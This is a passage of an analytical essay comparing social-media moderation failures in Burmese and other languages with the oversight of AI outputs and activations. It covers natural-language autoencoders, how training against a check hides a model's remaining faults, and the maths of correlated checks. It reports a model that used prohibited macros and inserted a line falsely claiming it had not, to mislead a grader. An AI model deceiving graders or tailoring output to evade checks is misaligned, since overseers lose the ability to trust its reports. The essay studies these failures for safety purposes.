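Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a translator for them out of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation, h, into a short English description. The other sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

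FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. Their system reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method is a kind of back-translation, and like ordinary back-translation, it can recover the original perfectly from a false translation. If one translator always renders the Burmese for "kill" as "rainbow", and a second always turns "rainbow" back into the Burmese for "kill", the original word is recovered even though the English is wrong. The training does not directly reward a description for being true, or even readable. It produces sensible English largely because the researchers begin by training both copies on text summaries that another Claude model wrote.

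*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how much depends on that first step, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, Claude deliberately wrote false descriptions for the initial training. The finished translator recovered the activations almost as well as one trained normally (0.68 against 0.70), although only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. In the normal version, the stage that rewards accurate recovery raised the recovery score but reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

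A little true information may be enough for a good score. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a translator trained only on the part of the description about the last word reached 0.67. Larger translators produce much better descriptions. The same study reports that for Anthropic's translator for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about its details were plausible. Yet that translator scored only 0.61 at recovering the activations, lower than the small one, so the score is a poor guide to whether the English is true.

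All these percentages concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text, but claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found partial substitutes. They checked whether the descriptions changed as expected when the situation changed, and found that the descriptions more often suggested the model suspected a test in real tests than in ordinary use. They also edited descriptions and adjusted the model's activations to match. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number while hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers used this method to change "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

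Their most convincing case is about language. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the message contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found questions that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

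The description was useful because it gave the researchers something specific to look for in material they could read. A description that mentions nothing suspicious gives them nothing to check, so it deserves much less trust. Even so, Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations, because models' written reasoning may reveal less and less.

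### Where the comparison breaks down

Premise 4 is therefore already true of some AI material. Premise 5 is harder to defend, because moderation and AI oversight differ in at least three important ways.

The simplest remedy for Facebook's moderation failures in Burmese was to hire more people who could read the language. For some AI outputs there may be no such people, which leaves an AI overseer in a worse position than Facebook. The cases are still relevant because for several years Facebook had so few Burmese readers that its checks worked much as they would have with none, and the cases show what those checks missed. Facebook also had help that an AI overseer might lack, since outsiders who could read the posts kept telling the company what was in them.

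That help often came too late. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most fields later research or experience corrects a mistake. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a sufficiently dangerous AI system before anyone found the error.

Researchers can practise on human languages because some people can read them. They could develop a method for overseeing output in Burmese without help from Burmese speakers, and then ask those speakers what it missed. This would be a sandwiching experiment with language as the missing skill. A method that failed on Burmese would probably fail on activations too, but one that succeeded might still fail on activations, because people who speak different languages probably have more concepts in common than people and AI models do.

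The second difference is that people wrote the posts, whereas an AI system writes its own output and its developer may train it on the results of the check. Users also adapt to moderation. Kenyans who wanted to spread hatred replaced a notorious code word with phrases from a popular song. But training can push a system to adapt far more often and more systematically. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when people train a system to win their approval, its remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones they are least likely to catch.

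Suppose, for example, that a model has 100 harmful habits and a check can detect 80 of them. Training on the check's results removes 90% of the detectable habits and none of the others. The model is much safer, with 28 harmful habits left, but the check can detect only eight of those. Its miss rate has risen from 20% to 71%, although the check has not changed. A developer who still used the old miss rate would estimate that ten harmful habits were left.

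A model can also learn to tailor its output to the check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task that prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut in computer code. Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it had not. Descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead that grader, but the model's visible output did not mention this.

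Oversight is probably harder for AI outputs that no human can read than it was in the moderation cases. However, a developer can send a model the same request a thousand times in any language, examine its activations and retrain it, and Facebook could do none of this with its users. These powers are the best reason to expect AI oversight to do better than moderation did, at least while people can still interpret the results.

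The last difference is that the platforms failed partly because they did not try hard enough. The evidence on spending suggests that this was largely true in Myanmar and Ethiopia. To that extent, those cases are weak evidence of what a determined overseer can achieve, and experiments such as sandwiching and debate are a better guide.

But a company's will to look for failures is hard to separate from its ability to find them. A failure that nobody at the company can read does the company little harm until an outsider exposes it, so a company under commercial pressure has less reason to look for one. AI developers are under commercial pressure too, and if no outsider can read the output either, they have even less reason to look. This is a guess about incentives, which nobody has measured.

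Premise 5 holds as a claim about how failures stay hidden, but not as a claim about how often they will happen, because the platforms made less effort than a careful AI developer might, while AI systems may put much more pressure on the checks.

### Two checks that miss the same things

A developer can use several checks together, such as reading the reasoning trace, translating the activations and asking an AI judge to review the output. Combining them helps less if they miss the same outputs.

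Suppose two checks each miss a share p of harmful outputs, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Both checks then miss a share of

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 20% and the misses are unrelated, the chance that both happen is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

| Correlation | Missed by both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
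|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, but one weak language is enough to produce it. Suppose a third of the harmful outputs are in a language that both checks handle badly. Each check misses 60% of those and none of the rest, so each misses 20% overall. Even if the checks' misses are independent within that language, both checks will miss 36% of its harmful outputs (0.6 × 0.6). That is 12% of all harmful outputs, the same as a correlation of 0.5 gives. An overseer who had measured only the 20% average and assumed that the misses were unrelated would expect 4%.

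Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect overlap. AI agents may share weights, training methods and data, and the people who review their work share biases. In content moderation, for example, Facebook's Arabic classifiers learned from the decisions of reviewers who often didn't know the dialect.

Comparing the two checks with each other would not reveal the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful outputs, each check flags 800 of them, and neither flags anything harmless. At a correlation of 0.5, they have 720 flags in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The same method gives 800 × 800 / 720, or about 889 harmful outputs. Between them the checks have flagged 880, so the overseer would conclude that they had missed only nine, when they had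 actually missed 120. The estimate assumes that the checks miss things independently, so it makes their coverage look more complete as their misses overlap more.

Adding a weaker check that works differently can catch more harmful outputs than adding a second good check of the same kind. If the first check misses 20% of harmful outputs and the weaker one misses 40%, but their misses are unrelated, the two together miss 8%, compared with 12% for the pair of better checks. In Myanmar, shared administrators and identical posts appearing within minutes of each other linked the military's pages, and people could see this without knowing Burmese. A developer can measure whether two AI checks differ enough only on harmful outputs that people have managed to read.
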